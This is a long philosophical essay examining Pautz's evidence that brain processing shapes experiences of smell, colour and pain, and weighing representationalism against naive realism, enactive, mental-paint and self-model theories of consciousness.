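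Pautz counts these cases in favour of internal dependence, but they seem to fit selection just as well. The two mirror-image forms of carvone smell different because they fit different receptors in the nose. In mice, different concentrations of one chemical can also activate very different sets of receptors. A naive realist can say that the nose detects a real difference between the molecules, and that people smell this difference.

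Chemicals that smell alike but differ in structure are a better test. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*, a review of research on smell, mentions molecules from five structural classes that all smell musky. In 2009 James Howard and colleagues scanned people while they smelled minty, woody and citrus chemicals. The team chose chemicals with very different structures within each group. Limonene and citral both smell of citrus, for example, but limonene's structure is if anything more like that of menthol, which smells of mint. In the posterior piriform cortex, at the back of the main cortical area for smell, odours that people rated as more alike produced more similar patterns of activity. Howard's team did not find this in the front part of the piriform cortex, the amygdala or the orbitofrontal cortex.

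A pair of mirror-image molecules that people cannot tell apart gives further evidence that processing after the nose matters. *Indistinguishable odour enantiomers* reports that the two forms produced different electrical responses in the nose but similar responses in the brain. As a check, the researchers tested 12 people with the two forms of limonene, which people can tell apart, and these produced different brain responses. With the indistinguishable pair, the nose responds to a difference that the person never smells, as happens with the extra cone signal in most women who have four types of cone. The person's experience matches the later response in the brain, but this only shows that later stages can lose information, which is another form of selection.

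Whether smell seems to match chemistry also depends on how hard one looks for a chemical explanation. In 2023 the smell researcher Joel Mainland, Brian Lee and others published a neural network that predicts how people will describe an unfamiliar molecule's smell from its structure. Pautz quotes Mainland's 2018 statement that no model could predict the quality of an odour from its chemistry, which is now out of date. Smell does depend on chemistry in a regular way, but the rule is very complicated. The network also learned from people's descriptions of smells, so it may have grouped molecules that have little in common apart from their effect on people.

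### Colour

Blue looks more like purple than like green. In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz argues that surfaces that look blue reflect light, if anything, more like surfaces that look green than surfaces that look purple. He cites brain scans by Brouwer and Heeger, who found that similar colours produce similar patterns of activity in human V4, an area of the visual cortex that responds strongly to colour.

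Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, measured the responses of individual cells in and around the same area in two monkeys. The animals stared at a spot while shapes appeared in 45 colours, each at three levels of brightness. The analysis covered 300 cells in *globs*, small patches that brain scans had shown to be especially responsive to colour, and 181 cells between these patches. For every pair of colours, the researchers calculated how differently the whole group of cells responded, then applied multidimensional scaling. The glob responses formed a circle in the order of the colour wheel, with bright and dark versions of the same hue close together.

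The monkeys did not judge how similar the colours were, so this result supports Pautz less strongly than it seems to. Bohon and colleagues compared the cells' responses with CIELUV, a standard colour space designed so that colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. Anyone can calculate a light's position in CIELUV from its spectrum and the standard colour-matching data. The cells' responses therefore also matched a physical measure, although only a creature with human eyes would have a reason to use it.

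The circle also appears too early in visual processing for V4 to have produced it. The researchers simulated 300 cells like those in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the thalamus's relay for vision, and differences among these cells' responses also correlated strongly with differences in CIELUV hue. This is expected, because the cone responses already allow for a circle.

Cells in V4 seem to be more selective for colour than relay cells, and their preferences seem to cover the colour circle more evenly. The simulated relay cells each responded to colours across about 180 degrees of the circle and mostly preferred four directions. The typical glob cell responded across about 84 degrees when the colours were as bright as the background, and the model that fitted the glob cells best spread their preferences almost evenly around the circle. That model fitted better than one with extra cells for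 red, yellow, green and blue, so these recordings don't explain why yellow looks like a colour in its own right, which the cones also left unexplained.

### Comparing one person's colours with another's

Comparisons of quality spaces usually assume that one person's red corresponds to another's. *Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport* drops this assumption and matches two sets of colours using only the distances within each set. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, which uses the method to compare how materials look with how people describe them, gives the quantity to minimise as the sum of

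(D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

over all the colours. D_ij is the distance between colours i and j for one person, D′_kl is the distance between colours k and l for another, and Γ_ik is how far the method matches i with k. Suppose that three colours are 3, 5 and 7 apart for both people. Only one way of pairing them off brings the sum to zero, so the method can find the right pairs without any labels. With the square in the table it would fail, because one can turn a square or flip it over in eight ways that leave all the distances the same.

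Genji Kawakita, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and others applied this method to people's judgments in *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025). When it compared groups of people with typical colour vision, it paired most colours in one group with the same colours in the other. It could not match colour-blind people with people who had typical vision. The method is a stricter test than an ordinary correlation, and the matches between groups with typical vision count against the idea that colours are arranged quite differently for different people with normal sight.

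But it doesn't show that the colours look the same to them. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used the same method to match people's colour judgments with those of large language models, computer programs trained mainly on text. Few people would conclude that these programs see red as humans do. A program can evidently learn from what people write which colours they find similar, so a shared arrangement doesn't establish a shared experience, or any experience at all.

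Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels (2025) predicted which colour someone was seeing from their brain responses, using a program that had learned only from other people's responses to colour. They aligned the brains by how each responded to different parts of the visual field. The predictions were better than chance, so different people's brains must respond to colours in partly similar ways. If internal dependence is true, this similarity is some reason to think that red looks much the same to different people. Using the similarity as evidence for internal dependence as well would be circular, since everyone in the study was also looking at the same lights.

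### Choosing the brain area afterwards

Researchers can compare responses in many brain areas and measure their similarity in several ways. If they try enough combinations of area and measure, one will probably match experience well by chance. Some match is also to be expected because brain activity produces people's reports of what they experience. When someone says that two smells are alike, some part of their brain must treat the two smells as alike.

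Smell is a good example of this problem. Gottfried, Winston and Dolan (2006), in *Dissociable Codes of Odor Quality and Odorant Structure in Human Piriform Cortex*, found separate responses to a molecule's structure and to the quality of its smell, and Howard's result fits theirs. But *Single‐Neuron Responses to Odor‐Related Words in the Human Amygdala*, a 2025 paper, describes conflicting results from Kehl and colleagues' recordings of single human cells. Cells in the piriform cortex mainly responded to the identity of the chemical, while activity in the amygdala and hippocampus reflected how people experienced the smell. Both results could be correct, because scans and single-cell recordings measure different things. But if one area matches the chemistry and another matches the experience, and which is which depends on the method, then the brain as a whole does not match experience better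 than the stimulus does.

A match between experience and activity in a particular brain area would be more convincing if researchers named the area in advance and then changed its activity. Bao, Raguet and colleagues (2016) took a step in this direction in *The role of piriform associative connections in odor categorization*. They gave people baclofen, a drug that weakens the connections within the piriform cortex. This disrupted the activity patterns that distinguish odours of the same category, so those patterns depend partly on processing in the cortex and not only on input from the nose.

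### Whether a more complicated property would match as well

In *No problem*, Hilbert and Klein defend against Pautz's objections tracking representationalism, the theory that the qualities people experience are physical properties their senses detect. They say they don't believe the whole theory, but they think his evidence doesn't refute it.

They first argue that experience can be badly correlated with a stimulus and still carry information about it. Pain is not proportional to temperature, but if each temperature produces a different amount of pain, one can still work out the temperature from the pain. Similarly, a thermometer can measure temperature accurately even if its marks get closer together towards the top. They also argue that the good match between experience and the brain is unsurprising, because a sense can only track something through orderly internal states.

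Smell may seem harder to match to the stimulus, because no simple chemical property corresponds to smelling minty. Hilbert and Klein compare this with seeing faces. No simple physical quantity corresponds to being a face either, yet nobody concludes that faces are in the head. Smell may involve similar recognition of complex patterns, since the posterior piriform cortex seems to recognise learned combinations of odours, such as the smell of chicken. The neural network that predicts smells from chemical structure gives this reply some support, because it shows that the two are related in a regular, though complicated, way.

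In *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism* (2014), Pautz replies that Hilbert and Klein have missed his argument, which depends on imaginary pairs of creatures who detect exactly the same properties. In one pair, Mild and Severe belong to different species. Each has a brain state that occurs when something between about 45.0 and 45.3 °C touches the leg, another for the next small range, and so on, but Severe's cells fire faster at each step. Pautz says that Severe would feel more pain. Hilbert and Klein agree, but explain the difference by saying that the two brains carry different information about the heat, as a coarse thermometer and a fine one do. Pautz points out that he had ruled this out, because Mild and Severe detect the same ranges with the same precision. He compares them to two devices that signal the same information about temperature with sounds, one always at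 a higher pitch than the other.

Pautz is right that once Hilbert and Klein accept that Mild and Severe feel different pains, a difference in precision can't be the reason. They would have done better to question whether Severe feels more pain. The data show that faster firing goes with more pain within one kind of brain, but not that a species whose cells always fire faster is always in more pain. Pain might depend on how fast the cells fire compared with that brain's usual range. Pautz also supposes that Severe reacts more strongly to heat. This makes his verdict more plausible, but the verdict then rests partly on behaviour, when the firing rates were meant to support it.

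Hilbert and Klein have a different answer for taste. Pautz imagines a berry that tastes foul to a creature it poisons and delicious to one that lives on it, although both detect the same chemical property. Hilbert and Klein reply that if the berry resembles different foods for the two creatures, the creatures must be tracking different things about it, perhaps including its effects on digestion. Pautz objects that people taste a berry before they digest it. That objection is not decisive, since bitterness could be a sign of poison as smoke is a sign of fire. However, if a defender of tracking may always find another property that fits the experience, no comparison between stimulus and experience could count against the theory.

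The best evidence would therefore come from changing how the brain responds while the stimulus and the sense organ stay the same. *De novo Emergence of Odor Category Representations in the Human Brain* describes an experiment close to this. People learned to associate unfamiliar odours with visual categories. This changed how they perceived the odours, and new patterns for each category appeared in several parts of the cortex. In the orbitofrontal and perirhinal cortex, larger changes in the brain's response predicted larger changes in perception. The chemicals stayed the same, so the brain's new way of grouping the odours may have changed how they smelled. People might instead have rated two odours as more alike because they remembered that both belonged with the same pictures.

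Together with the hypnosis studies and the coloured filters that shifted people's unique yellow, this makes internal dependence more likely than not, at least for pain, smell and some features of colour. The matches between quality spaces and brain responses add less support than Pautz thinks, because much of the structure in loudness and colour is already present in the ear and the eye. *In Defense of the Armchair* argues that findings like these count against naive realism only given assumptions that naive realists reject. That may be true of any one experiment. But someone who accepts selection alone has to explain each of these changes separately, as an illusion, a shift of attention or a newly detected property, while internal dependence explains them all in the same way.

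## Whether the evidence supports a representational theory of consciousness

Internal dependence probably holds for pain, smell and some features of colour, so the brain does more than determine which properties of the world a person detects. This doesn't show that experience consists in representing the world, because several rival theories also give the brain's processing a large role, and the best-known form of representationalism gives it very little.

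### What representationalists claim

Representationalists agree that two experiences can't differ in phenomenal character, or what they are like to have, unless they differ in what they represent. If a strawberry looks a deeper red at a second glance, the second experience must represent it as a deeper red, or as different in some other way. On this view, a change in the brain can change what an experience is like only if it also changes what the experience represents.

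A representational theory of consciousness is easiest to defend within a single sense. Seeing that a coin is round and feeling its roundness inside a pocket are very different experiences, although both represent the same shape. Representationalists can reply that sight also represents the coin's colour, and touch its coldness, or that seeing and feeling represent the shape in different ways.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) distinguishes weak representationalism, which holds that experiences always represent something but may have other qualities as well, from strong representationalism. The strong form, which is the more disputed, holds that representing things in the right way is enough to give an experience its quality. The claim that experiences differ only when what they represent differs falls between the two, because two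 things can always vary together without being the same thing.

Strong representationalists need the words "in the right way" because a person can represent redness by saying "red", waving semaphore flags or pointing to a colour chart, and none of these makes anything look red. The philosopher Michael Tye therefore requires the representation to be independent of concepts and available for thought. William Lycan appeals to the role the representation plays in the person's mind.

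Representationalists disagree about where an experience gets its content. Tye and Fred Dretske defend tracking representationalism, which Pautz describes as a thermometer model of consciousness in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*. On this theory, the redness of a strawberry is a physical property of its surface, a way of reflecting light. A brain state represents that property because its function is to occur when the property is present. Pautz thinks the best argument for this theory comes from the experience of space. An experience of a tomato matches the world only if something round is there, and it's hard to see how firing neurons could be related to roundness unless round things normally caused them to fire.

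Sydney Shoemaker, David Chalmers and Pautz are brain-based representationalists. They think the brain's processing determines which qualities a person represents, but they disagree about whether objects have those qualities. For Shoemaker, the quality a strawberry seems to have is a power to cause experiences of a certain kind, and the strawberry really has this power. (This is nearly circular, because an experience belongs to that kind because it represents the power to cause experiences of that kind.) Chalmers and Pautz think nothing outside the mind is coloured in the way things appear to be. The strawberry reflects light, and people's brains lead them to represent it as covered in a quality it lacks.

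### Hallucination and transparency

After a flashbulb goes off, someone may see a green patch on a white wall. Nothing on the wall is green, and presumably nothing in the person's brain is green either, so it can seem that the patch must be non-physical. Bertrand Russell called the things people directly experience "sense-data", and a sense-datum could be green even if nothing in the room was.

Representationalists avoid this conclusion by saying that the experience represents a green patch but no such patch exists. Similarly, someone can fear a burglar when the house is empty, and nobody thinks the burglar must therefore be inside the person's head.

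For the same reason, representationalists don't have to say that people perceive an inner picture. When someone sees a strawberry, the experience is a representation, but the person sees the strawberry. French and Phillips (2023) point out in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science* that representationalists and naive realists agree that the objects of perception exist independently of the mind. The popular claim that people experience only a model in the brain is closer to Russell's theory than to representationalism. A representationalist would say that people perceive the world by having a model of it.

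Hallucination is also the basis of one of the two main arguments for representationalism. A hallucinated strawberry could look exactly like a real one, and representationalists can explain both experiences in the same way, since both represent a red fruit and only one of them is correct. Naive realists can't explain both in the same way, because in the hallucination there is no strawberry to be part of the experience. Many of them follow M. G. F. Martin, who thinks the character of a hallucination is nothing more than the person's inability to tell it apart, by reflection, from really perceiving something. They add that things of different kinds can be impossible to tell apart, as when a bar of soap looks just like a lemon. This view is consistent, but it describes a vivid experience only by what the person is unable to do.

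The other argument is from *transparency*. The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested looking at a tree and trying to attend to the features of the experience instead of the tree's. People seem to find only more features of the tree, such as the green of its leaves. If experiences had qualities of their own, people would presumably notice them.

There may be exceptions. A philosopher replying to critics on the Brains blog (2018) allows that vision's point of view belongs to the experience itself, because people always see an arrangement of objects in one of many possible ways. Blur may be another exception. When short-sighted people take off their glasses, a strawberry looks blurred, but it doesn't look as if it has fuzzy edges. Tye answers that blurred vision represents less, since it doesn't specify exactly where the edges are. This seems right for blur, and a similar answer may work for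 viewpoint, because vision can represent where an object is in relation to the viewer.

Representationalists need both of these arguments, because each works against only one kind of rival. Naive realists accept transparency and often start from it, so it can't count against them. Philosophers who think experiences are inner states with qualities of their own can easily explain hallucination, because the same inner state could occur without the strawberry.

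### Pautz's argument from science

Pautz adds an argument against a version of the theory that he calls basic naive realism, and this one doesn't depend on hallucination. He returns to his two imaginary people, here called Ann and Bo, who belong to different species. Their eyes detect the same property of a blue ball, in the way that is normal for each, but their brains process it differently. Ann's brain groups the ball with purple grapes, while Bo's groups it with a green leaf.

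1. Ann and Bo have different experiences of the ball.
2. On basic naive realism, the character of a normal experience comes entirely from the properties that the person perceives.
3. On basic naive realism, people perceive a property if their brains detect it in the normal way and make it available for thought. Ann and Bo therefore perceive the same colour.
4. So if basic naive realism were true, Ann and Bo would have the same experience.
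5. Basic naive realism is therefore false.

Brain-based representationalists can easily accept the opening premise, internal dependence, because they can say that Ann's brain leads her to represent the ball as bluish while Bo's leads him to represent it as greenish. Basic naive realists can't easily accept it. In *Naïve Realism and the Science of Sensory Consciousness*, Pautz compares the brain, as they understand it, to a window shade. A person and a Martian might have very different shades, but both have the same view once the shades are open.

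Pautz also objects to the view, usual among basic naive realists, that sounds had a loudness, and objects a colour, before any animal could hear or see. The loudness of two tones depends on whether they fall within the same critical band. Naive realists would have to say that this rule already applied to the sound of a falling tree millions of years before there were ears, and that nothing explains it. On Pautz's view, loudness depends on the brain's response, and the way hearing works explains why that response depends on the critical bands.

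This is an advantage for loudness, but Pautz's own theory also needs unexplained rules. Suppose that a brain exactly like that of someone seeing a tomato formed by chance in a vat, with no body, ancestors or contact with anything round. Tracking representationalism implies that it would have no such experience, because none of its states would have the function of detecting anything. Pautz's theory implies that it would have an experience of something round. He admits that no physical relation connects this brain with roundness, so he has to treat representing roundness as a basic, non-physical relation. A huge number of basic laws would then have to link patterns of neural firing with the qualities they represent. He also admits that it seems arbitrary for a pattern of firing to yield roundness rather than some other shape.

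### The same evidence against tracking

Pautz's argument works equally well against tracking representationalism. Ann's and Bo's brain states have the function of detecting the same property, so the theory implies that those states represent the same thing and that Ann and Bo have the same experience. Pautz acknowledges that Tye's theory faces the same kind of problem as basic naive realism. He used the evidence against tracking representationalism before he used it against naive realism.

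The evidence therefore supports theories on which the brain shapes experience, whether or not they are representational. Suppose someone gives five theories a probability of 20% each: tracking representationalism, brain-based representationalism, basic naive realism, and two non-representational theories on which the brain helps to determine what experience is like. Representationalism then has a probability of 40%. If internal dependence rules out tracking representationalism and basic naive realism, and fits the other three theories equally well, each of those three rises to about 33%. Only one of them is representational, so the probability of representationalism falls from 40% to about 33%. Other starting probabilities would give other results, but ruling out theories on both sides doesn't by itself favour either side.

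Pautz's version of representationalism also loses much of what made the theory attractive. Many philosophers adopted it because they hoped to explain consciousness in terms of representation, and representation in terms of physical relations such as tracking. Pautz keeps the first explanation but gives up the second. A representationalist could try to keep the tracking theory for shapes and use the brain-based theory only for colours, smells and pains. Pautz thinks that the experience of space also has internal dependence, though there is less evidence for that.

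### How naive realists can reply

Naive realists can accept that the brain does complicated work. French and Phillips describe John Campbell's analogy of a kind of glass that stays transparent only if something constantly adjusts it to suit the scene behind it. The adjustments might be elaborate and depend on calculating what the scene probably contains, but their purpose would still be to let people see through the glass.

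French and Phillips conclude that naive realists can accept everything vision scientists say about representations in the brain. Those representations help explain how people come to see the strawberry, but seeing it need not consist in having them, just as the chemistry of clay doesn't settle what a statue is. If this is right, a scientist can agree with Helmholtz and Seth that the brain infers the causes of its signals and still be a naive realist, so the success of predictive theories of the brain is not evidence for a representational theory of experience.

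Campbell's analogy doesn't by itself explain how Ann and Bo could differ. The philosopher Peter Epstein, who rejects naive realism but thinks its critics misuse science, offers naive realists an explanation in *In Defense of the Armchair*. Campbell has suggested that a brain can reveal the colours only if its responses share the colours' structure. Blue is more like purple than like green, and Ann's brain responses reflect this while Bo's don't. On this explanation, Ann sees the ball's colour, while Bo detects only how it reflects light.

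On this version Ann and Bo do have different experiences, but Epstein thinks naive realists would probably have to say that Bo's species has no colour experience at all, even though it has healthy eyes and sorts objects by the light they reflect. The reply also assumes that human brains are the ones that match the colours. People know that blue is more like purple than like green mainly because it looks that way to them, so a philosopher from Bo's species could use the same argument to conclude that humans see no colours.

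Epstein also questions whether the evidence for internal dependence is as strong as Pautz thinks. Scientists found that brain responses match the similarity of smells only after a complicated statistical analysis, and a simpler analysis of the same scans found little difference between the responses to different odours. If complicated measures of brain responses are acceptable, complicated measures of the chemicals should be too. This is a good objection to the evidence from matching, but not to the experiments in which the brain's response changed while the stimulus stayed the same.

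French and Phillips's version of naive realism allows for such changes. In *Austerity and Illusion* (2020), they reject the principle that experiences can differ only if the scenes presented differ. Their example is a red car that looks orange under a street lamp. The driver is aware of the car's redness by day and by night, but perceives it differently at night. On their view, an experience always includes both what someone perceives and the way they perceive it.

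In *A Change of Perspective*, French and Phillips apply this to a tree that looks small because it is far away. A 20-metre tree 60 metres away fills about 19 degrees of the visual field, the same as a tree about 3.3 metres tall at 10 metres. They say that the viewer sees the distant tree's real size, but in a way that affects the viewer much as a small tree nearby would. The tree can therefore look both large and small, as a child can resemble two parents who look nothing alike.

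They developed this account partly in response to experiments by Carl Granrud. When people had to match how big a white disc looked from 61 metres, they chose discs that were on average 20% too small, compared with 10% at a shorter distance. The image in the eye shrinks much more than that, so people weren't simply reporting the size of that image. Gary Hatfield argues that the apparent size depends on how far the visual system underestimates distance, which is a fact about the viewer, not the disc. If he is right, a basic naive realist will struggle to find a property of the disc that matches its apparent size.

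How people perceive can also depend on differences in their brains, so two people can see the same colour differently. In *A Look at French and Phillips' Naïve Realism*, Pautz agrees that this lets French and Phillips accommodate internal dependence, the fact that experience depends partly on the brain, and even suggests that it may be the best argument for their view. The evidence he collected for brain-based representationalism therefore supports at least one form of naive realism too.

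Pautz objects that "a way of perceiving" is hardly an explanation. French and Phillips admit that they have no general account of such ways and think none is possible. They do explain particular cases, such as the tree, but they rely partly on how things affect the viewer. Pautz suggests they could say that the ball strikes Ann as bluish and Bo as greenish. This account would be clear, but very close to saying that Ann and Bo represent the ball in those ways. French and Phillips reject it because they think being struck by something is a reaction to an experience, not part of it.

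In Pautz's best counterexample, one tomato is orange and another is red but looks exactly the same shade of orange because of unusual lighting. French and Phillips have to say that the two experiences differ in character, since one includes orangeness and the other redness. But the viewer can't find any difference between them, and phenomenal character was supposed to be what an experience is like for the person who has it. Byrne and Green (2025), in *Whither Naïve Realism?*, also think that illusions are the best test of the two theories. They write that, on naive realism, illusions never involve an error in perception itself. A representationalist can simply say that the red tomato looks orange but isn't.

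Naive realists often reply that their theory deserves the benefit of the doubt because it is how everyone ordinarily thinks of seeing. Allen, Fischer and Engelhardt (2025), in *Scientific or naïve?*, tested this assumption by asking people to rate the scientific accuracy of statements about vision. Their results suggest that ordinary thinking includes both the idea that people see things directly and the idea that they see them indirectly. Naive realism may still be true, but it is probably not the common-sense view.

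### Experience as something an animal does

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë reject the assumption that an experience is a state of the brain or the mind. In *A Sensorimotor Account of Vision and Visual Consciousness* (2001), they describe seeing as something an animal does. O'Regan often gives the example of feeling that a sponge is soft, which consists of pressing it and knowing how it will give way. Similarly, seeing a strawberry consists of exploring it while knowing how the signals from the eyes will change if the viewer moves their head or turns the fruit. This activity involves the brain, the body and the strawberry.

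Pautz groups this view with tracking representationalism, because both make experience depend on an animal's physical relations with its surroundings. But O'Regan and Noë can accept that Ann and Bo have different experiences, because the two sort the ball differently and so deal with it differently. The case would be a problem for their view only if Ann and Bo had different experiences but the same abilities. Such a pair would be very hard to identify, since researchers learn about experience from what people and animals do.

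Dreams and brain implants are harder to explain, because they involve experience with little or no exploration. Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli consider the extreme case, a brain kept alive in a vat, in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011). To keep the brain working normally, the vat would have to supply it with the right chemicals, remove its waste and respond to its signals from moment to moment. They conclude that the vat would be a substitute body, so the example doesn't show that a brain could have experiences by itself.

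Thompson and Cosmelli are probably right about what the vat would need. But something can be necessary for an experience without being part of it, just as a radio needs power but the power supply isn't part of the music. They therefore have to show that the body helps to make an experience what it is, as well as keeping the brain alive. The experiments on moulded ears and coloured filters give them some support, since people's experience changed as they got used to altered signals. But those changes also left traces in the brain, and a brain-based representationalist would say that the traces are enough to explain the change in experience.

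### Mental paint

Ned Block thinks that experiences represent the world but also have qualities of their own, which he calls *mental paint*. An artist can represent a strawberry with oil paint, and a printer can represent the same strawberry with dots of ink. The paint and the ink have properties that aren't part of what they represent. Block doesn't mean that there is anything red in the brain. On his view, two experiences could represent the same thing and still differ in what they are like.

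Internal dependence fits the mental paint theory as well as it fits brain-based representationalism. Block can say that Ann and Bo both represent the ball's real colour, but that their brains use different paint. Comparing brain responses with quality spaces can't decide between the theories, because people will judge the same colours to be alike whether the brain changes the paint or the content.

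Block also has a simpler account of who is right about the ball. If Ann represents it as bluish and Bo represents it as greenish, they seem to disagree. Chalmers and Pautz have to say that both are wrong, because nothing has the colours that people experience. Shoemaker can say that both are right, because the ball has the power to look bluish to Ann and greenish to Bo. For Block, there needn't be any disagreement, just as two maps of a city can show the parks in different colours without conflicting.

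In 2010 Block added an argument from attention. When people attend to a faint striped pattern without moving their eyes, its contrast looks slightly stronger. It would be odd to call either experience, with or without attention, an illusion. But if neither is mistaken, both seem to represent the same contrast correctly, even though they differ. Representationalists can reply that people see contrast only roughly. If the true contrast is 22%, one experience might represent it as between 18% and 24% and the other as between 20% and 26%. Both would be correct but would differ in content.

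David Papineau separates experience from the world more completely. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, he agrees that sensory experience has a rich structure, in which clusters of features persist over time and seem like objects. But he thinks that nothing in the nature of these features connects them with the outside world. They can still be useful because, like Helmholtz's signs, they normally occur when certain things are present.

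Transparency is the main difficulty for Block and Papineau. The redness seems to be on the strawberry, so if it is really a quality of the experience, people must constantly mistake a quality of their experience for a quality of the strawberry. This objection is weak coming from Chalmers and Pautz, because they also think that people are constantly mistaken about where colours are. It is stronger coming from Shoemaker, on whose theory the strawberry really has the quality it seems to have.

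### Whether brain activity represents anything

All forms of representationalism assume that an experience can be right or wrong about the world. This requires more than varying with something in the world, which is often enough for neuroscientists to say that a cell represents a colour or a direction. The rings in a tree trunk vary with the tree's age, but they aren't right or wrong about it.

Romain Brette, a neuroscientist who has worked on hearing, makes a similar objection in *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019). A cell's firing depends on many things, so a researcher can infer one of them from it only by keeping the others fixed. On the balance account of how people hear direction, for example, cells on the left side of the brain might fire 30 times a second either for a loud sound on the left or for a quiet sound on the right. A researcher who plays only loud sounds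 can tell the direction from those cells alone, but the brain can't, because the sounds that reach it vary in loudness.

The two sides together do better, because the right side might fire 90 times for the loud sound and only 10 times for the quiet one. Brette objects to the step from correlation to representation, not to Craik's idea of a model. He thinks the brain has to build a model from the relations between sensory signals and the animal's own actions, and that a list of firing rates lacks the necessary structure. Studies of quality spaces go a little further than a simple correlation, because they compare relations among responses with relations among colours or smells. But they don't show that the rest of the brain uses those relations.

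The philosopher Frances Egan goes further in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). She thinks that a theory of vision has to specify what a circuit computes, and that what the circuit represents is a gloss that theorists add for their own purposes. For example, a circuit might compute how sharply brightness changes across the image in the eye. Sharp changes usually come from the edges of objects, so theorists find it helpful to say that the circuit represents edges. In an animal whose surroundings contained mostly shadows, it would be more helpful to say that the same circuit represents shadows.

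If Egan is right, strong representationalists can't use the neuroscientists' notion of representation. How a strawberry looks to someone doesn't depend on what theorists find helpful, so it can't consist in content that depends on that. Pautz can avoid this problem because his theory doesn't need the word "represent". He says that to have an experience is for things to seem a certain way to the person, and that his view could be called the "seeming theory" instead. This protects the theory from Brette's and Egan's objections, but it also means that finding representations in the cortex is not, by itself, evidence for it.

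### What a smell represents

Smell is a good test of whether all experience represents the world, because the smell of strawberries can seem to be just a pleasant state of the person smelling them. Lycan once thought that smells appear this way, but he argues that smell still represents clouds of molecules in the air and, through them, the things that gave them off. The experience of smelling an artificial strawberry scent would then be correct about the air but misleading about whether there is any fruit.

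Clare Batty more cautiously proposes that a smell represents only that something nearby has a certain quality, without picking out a particular object. A person who smells smoke because of a nose disorder would then be wrong because nothing there has that quality. This fits the fact that smells have hardly any location, and it still allows smell to be mistaken. The account is plausible, but it says smells represent so little that someone who denies they represent anything could explain the same facts. That person could say that the smell is a mere sensation and that the mistake is in the belief it leads to.

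This is a particular problem for Pautz's argument, because pain and smell provide some of the best evidence for internal dependence but are also among the experiences that least obviously represent anything. Vision most clearly represents the world, but much of the evidence from colour is compatible with selection. A philosopher could therefore accept internal dependence for pain and smell, treat them as sensations without content, and remain a tracking representationalist or a naive realist about sight. The shift in people's unique yellow caused by coloured filters is some evidence against this compromise, but it concerns only one point on the colour circle.

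### How the theories compare

All the theories allow selection, so only internal dependence and hallucination separate them.

| Theory | Selection | Internal dependence | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic naive realism | Yes: the brain reveals some properties and not others | No | Needs a separate account |
| Naive realism on which the brain must match the colours | Yes | Partly: a brain with the wrong structure reveals no colours | Needs a separate account |
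| French and Phillips's naive realism | Yes | Yes: the brain affects the way a person perceives a property | Needs a separate account |
| Tracking representationalism | Yes: brain states track some properties and not others | No | The brain state keeps its function when the property is absent |
| Brain-based representationalism | Yes | Yes: the brain determines which qualities a person represents | The content is the same, but no object matches it |
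| Enactive view | Yes: different bodies explore different properties | Yes, if the difference affects how the animal deals with things | Hard to explain without appealing to the body or to past exploration |
| Mental paint | Yes | Yes: the brain determines the paint | The same paint occurs without the object |

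## Whether being a model explains having experience

If brain-based representationalism is right, a strawberry looks red to someone because their brain represents it in a certain way. That would explain why it looks red rather than green, but not why the person experiences it at all, since much modelling in brains and machines seems to happen without experience.

Some of the brain's models may never enter experience, such as the squat model of the hand that people use to locate their hidden knuckles. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, mention women whose brains included their feathered hats in their model of the body, which let them get into a car without hitting the feathers. They could presumably do this without thinking about the hat. Models are common outside brains too. Metzinger (2004), in *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience*, cites a 1970 proof by Conant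 and Ashby that anything that regulates a complex system will become a model of it, but few people think that the regulators in a power station are conscious.

Blackmore said that all models are conscious, which avoids having to distinguish conscious models from unconscious ones but doesn't explain why being a model should involve experience. Most other defenders of the inside-view account think that only some models are conscious, and they have tried to work out what is special about those.

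### Metzinger's self-model

In Metzinger's theory, the brain's overall model of the world contains a model of the creature itself, including its body, emotions and thoughts. The self-model is at the centre because the body is the only object that sends signals to the brain all the time. Metzinger thinks there are no selves, only self-models and what they represent.

His examples show how easily this model can change. Astronauts who have been in space for a while lose the feeling of which end of the body is up. A touch on the sole of the foot restores it at once, and a tap on the head turns it upside down. In another example, Philip, a patient of the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran, had a phantom arm that felt frozen. Philip put his good arm into a box with a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where the missing arm would have been. When he tried to move both arms, he felt the phantom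 move, which Metzinger takes to be movement of the self-model. The phantom froze again when he closed his eyes.

Metzinger thinks such models are special because the system cannot recognise them as models. He calls this *transparency*. Harman uses the word in a related sense, but Metzinger applies it to the model itself. A transparent model of a strawberry contains no information that it is a model, so the strawberry simply seems to be there. Metzinger suggests that the early stages of processing happen too fast for introspection to detect. There was no selection pressure to change this, since treating the model as the world took few resources and worked well enough. The brain also models the relation between the self and the object, as in "I am now looking at this strawberry". Metzinger argues that when the self-model is also transparent, the creature has a first-person perspective.

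Metzinger considers the objection that a system could put a model of itself at the centre of its model of the world and still have only a model, not a conscious self. He replies that a system which can't recognise its self-model as a model must take what it represents for reality. But this assumes that things already seem some way to the system. Kelvin's tide predictor can't recognise its pulleys as a model, yet it has no experience of the tide coming in. Transparency, the inability to recognise a model as a model, may explain why experience feels like direct contact with the world, but only for a creature that already has experience.

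Transparency doesn't seem to be necessary for experience either. People in lucid dreams know that they are dreaming and still see colours, and Metzinger accepts that such dreams are not fully transparent. He also accepts that experience without a self may occur in some mystical states and in severe depersonalisation. He distrusts the reports, though, because the people who give them claim to remember, as part of their own lives, an experience in which they were absent. *Consciousness in active inference* ties consciousness to a different kind of self-model, in which a creature keeps evaluating how well things are going for the kind of creature it is. The loss of the sense of self on psychedelic drugs challenges that theory too.

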